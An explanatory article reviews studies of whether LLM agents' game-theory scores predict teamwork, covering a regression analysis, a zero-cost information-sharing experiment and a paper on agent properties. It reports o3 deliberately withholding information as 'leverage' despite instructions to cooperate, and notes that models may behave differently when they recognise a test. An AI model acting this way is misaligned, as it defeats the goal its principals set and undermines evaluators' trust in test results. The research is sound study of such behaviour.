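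The budget was rarely scarce, although it was meant to make this a test of cooperation under scarcity. Budgets ranged from 50 cents to 10 dollars. At the prices the researchers set, a typical run cost about 15 cents, and only the two Qwen3.6 models averaged more than 50 cents. In the study's first version, from April 2026, budget size had no clear effect on any of the three grades. The agents also shared one goal and gained nothing by using more than their share. The reports therefore depend far more on coordination and ability than on willingness to give something up.

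### What the games predicted

The researchers predicted each grade from a weighted sum:

grade = constant + game scores + ability measures + conditions + error

The ability measures covered general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, the model's size and whether it was a reasoning model. The April version had no mathematics score and covered 34 models and 1,462 conditions in the team tasks. The table gives that version's estimates of how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game score rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

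| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort, weakest-link game** | 0.048* | 0.091* | 0.150* |
| **Contribution, collective-risk game** | 0.000 | 0.012* | −0.004 |
| **Withdrawal, O-Ring game** | −0.008* | −0.146* | −0.216* |
| **Amount taken, common-pool game** | −0.022 | 0.827* | 0.748* |
| **Amount taken, common-pool game with punishment** | −0.006 | −0.632* | −0.578* |
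| **Public goods game** | −0.041* | 0.321* | 0.001 |

In the ordinary common-pool game, models that took more for themselves produced better reports, but in the version with punishment, taking more predicted worse reports. If one cooperative disposition improved teamwork, cooperative play should predict better reports in every game. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models that take more in the ordinary game also produce more output at each stage of the work, and they attribute the result in the punishment version to insensitivity to sanctions. Both explanations are possible, but they describe different properties.

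The two common-pool coefficients are also too large to take literally. A model one standard deviation above average in the first game and average in the second would gain 0.83 in quality, almost the whole scale, but one that far above average in both would gain only about 0.20. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the gap between two similar scores, and a few models with an unusual gap could strongly influence it.

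The O-Ring result is hard to describe as cooperation or greed. Kumar and colleagues interpreted high withdrawal in April as disengagement from joint work, and their October abstract contrasts investing in team production with "greedy strategies". But in this game a withdrawal is a worker's contribution to production, and it is deducted from that worker's earnings. If all ten workers withdraw 6 units, both teams succeed and each worker earns 14 points. If one withdraws 5, that worker's team falls just short, the project fails, and everyone loses points. If all withdraw 10, the project succeeds but each earns only 10. So neither withdrawing too little nor withdrawing too much lets a worker profit at others' expense.

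When the researchers expanded the study to 41 models in October, only the O-Ring score kept the same sign for all three grades. Weakest-link effort, which had been positive for all three in April, no longer was. The two common-pool games still had large coefficients with opposite signs for quality.

### How certain the predictions are

The October regression covers 3,473 conditions, but each model has only one set of game scores. Eleven of its predictors, six for games and five for ability, vary only between models, so their effects have to be estimated from 41 models. Eleven columns of random numbers would explain about 28 per cent of the variation in those models' average grades.

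The stated equation also has no separate term for each model, so it treats a model's conditions as independent once the predictors are known. But a model may write better reports than its predictors imply under every budget and on every dataset. If such stable differences accounted for a fifth of the unexplained variation in the April data, which has about 43 conditions per model, the design effect would be about 9.4 and the margins of error would be roughly three times as wide as published. The intervals for weakest-link effort would then include zero for quality and completeness but not for accuracy, while the O-Ring intervals would include zero only for accuracy.

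The amount of data also varied widely between models. In the October version, a reasoning variant of Granite 4.0 Tiny completed 179 conditions and Gemma 4 31B completed six. The two Qwen3.6 models and the two largest Gemma 4 models, among the strongest in the study, account for about 1 per cent of the conditions in total, so the results mostly describe small, older models.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the main alternative explanation, which is that more capable models may both play the games better and write better reports. They therefore claim only that the scores predict the grades, not that cooperativeness causes them. Controlling for ability helps, but the ability benchmarks don't measure everything a team needs, such as using tools reliably over a long task. In April's results, better general knowledge unexpectedly predicted lower-quality reports. The researchers attribute this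 to overlap between the predictors, which could also distort the coefficients for the games.

They made several other checks:

- **Noise in the game scores.** The statistical model treats each game score as an estimate and gives less weight to extreme scores that are imprecise. It fits the scores and the grades together, so the grades can influence the estimated scores. The October version adds an analysis in two stages.
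- **Grading.** A second language model graded 1,239 of the conditions. The two graders correlated at 0.88 for quality, 0.83 for completeness and 0.59 for accuracy. On 50 reports that two experts also rated, the main grader was off by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Random errors of that size matter little over thousands of reports, but a preference for one family's style would not average out.
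- **Rewording.** The researchers compared a formal, numbered version of the game prompts with one in ordinary prose. The average distance from the social optimum hardly differed, so they used the formal version for the rest of the study.

The rewording check doesn't show that models keep their rank, because the average can stay stable even if the order changes. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare each model's scores under the two wordings.

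Two further results are evidence against a single cooperative disposition that carries over from games to teamwork. Prompting models to think about what others know and want brought their play closer to the optimum, but did not clearly improve the accuracy or quality of their reports. Models that played more cooperatively did not clearly use more cooperative language with their teammates, although a sample of 41 models is too small to rule out a moderate link.

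The study's practical claim is easier to defend than its claim about a disposition. About 20 simulations are enough to estimate a model's game score, and they use fewer than 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). One report takes tens or hundreds of thousands, so even a modest prediction from game scores would be useful. A good test would be to fit the formula to 11 model families and use it to predict the grades of the twelfth, because a buyer usually wants to know about a model that nobody has yet tried in a team.

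### When helping costs nothing

A team of agents can produce a poor report because they were unwilling to help each other or because they were unable to do the work. A 2026 experiment with eight models separated these causes in a simulated company where agents gave up nothing by helping.

Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds. The experimenters divided 100 pieces of information among them, and each task required four pieces, so agents had to ask each other for what they lacked. An agent earned revenue by completing its own tasks, and sending information neither cost nor earned it anything. The experimenters prompted every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

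A simple script that always asked, sent and submitted at the right time completed 204 tasks, which served as the optimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent. OpenAI's more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent.

The experimenters then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, an agent only had to ask for the right information and submit its tasks, so failures pointed to a lack of competence. When software made all the requests, the agent mainly had to send what others asked for, so failures pointed to a lack of willingness. These are the shares of the optimum that six of the models reached:

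| | Normal conditions | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 46% | 75% | 70% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30% | 26% | 86% |
| **o3** | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 6% | 14% | 30% |

GPT-5 mini and o3 were the best at completing their own tasks but the worst at helping others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the opposite weakness, sharing readily but doing poorly at asking and submitting. Under normal conditions, it scored only 9 points below GPT-5 mini.

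o3 was more helpful than the 15 per cent figure suggests, because it answered about 62 per cent of requests. Each task needs four pieces, and if each piece arrives with a probability of 0.62, all four arrive 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴). GPT-5 mini answered 65 per cent of requests, for which the same calculation gives 18 per cent, close to its actual result of 19. A moderate reluctance to share can therefore greatly reduce how much work a team completes.

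o3's written thoughts suggest that it withheld information on purpose. About 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding, leverage or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such thoughts. But o3-mini, which also lost output by failing to share, had almost none, so withholding doesn't always come with this kind of reasoning.

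Two attempted remedies make it less clear whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they sent almost tripled o3's output, which fits a lack of willingness. But telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks raised o3's output by 83 per cent without any bonus. For GPT-5 mini, these instructions helped more than the bonus (99 per cent against 75). Some of the apparent unwillingness may have been a misunderstanding of what the goal required.

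The models kept nearly the same order when the setup changed. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between runs of 20 and 30 rounds, and 0.93 between runs with 10 and 20 agents. Performance on this one task is therefore fairly stable, as people's behaviour is when they repeat a game. However, all eight models date from 2025, and the experimenters did not compare their results with game scores, so it is unknown whether o3's reluctance to cooperate would also have appeared in a public goods game.

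### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

*Agent properties for safe interactions* (2025) argues that further experiments with prisoner's dilemmas are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It gives four reasons:

1. Simple games leave out too much to generalise, while in complex scenarios it is hard to tell cooperativeness from reasoning ability.
2. Models react to wording that has nothing to do with the game's structure, and they have probably read about the classic games in training.
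3. A model that doesn't pursue goals competently may cooperate by accident, which could falsely reassure testers.
4. Models may recognise an artificial game as a test and behave differently in it.

The third reason has become weaker as models have improved, but the other three still apply. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round of Affonso's games looks strategic rather than accidental.

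The proposed alternative is to measure narrower properties of an agent and to study separately how each affects groups of agents. These properties include altruism, spite, keeping commitments, judging whom to trust, following norms and resisting exploitation. A tester can then measure one property in many tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from the wording of any one task. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later conference version of the argument, adds properties that only appear when agents interact.

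Separate measurements would also distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma would get a perfect cooperation rate. But the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, points out that such an agent is easy to exploit, so few companies would use it.

A test doesn't have to resemble real work to predict it. If a few cheap games predict how well teams of agents write scientific reports, their simplicity is an advantage. Kumar and colleagues' results offer some support for this, but their six games did not include the prisoner's dilemma. The coefficients for the most similar games, the common-pool and public goods games, changed sign from one grade to another. Only the O-Ring game's score had a consistent sign, and selfishness has little to do with success in that game.

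Those results are at least as consistent with the proposal to measure separate properties as with a single disposition. Each game could test something narrower, such as confidence in others' effort or sensitivity to punishment. Separate measures were useful in the experiment with free help, where a single score for output would have hidden the difference between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Narrower properties need the same checks as cooperativeness. "Keeps commitments" could mean different things in a negotiation and in a coding team, and with more than 20 properties, researchers must validate many more tests on the same few dozen models. *Agent properties for safe interactions* acknowledges that its approach depends on defining the properties well, and it keeps a role for simulated dilemmas in checking predictions. A tester could measure how readily agents share information and how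 well they complete tasks alone, use these measurements to predict which teams will fail when sharing puts an agent at a disadvantage, and then run the dilemma to check the prediction.
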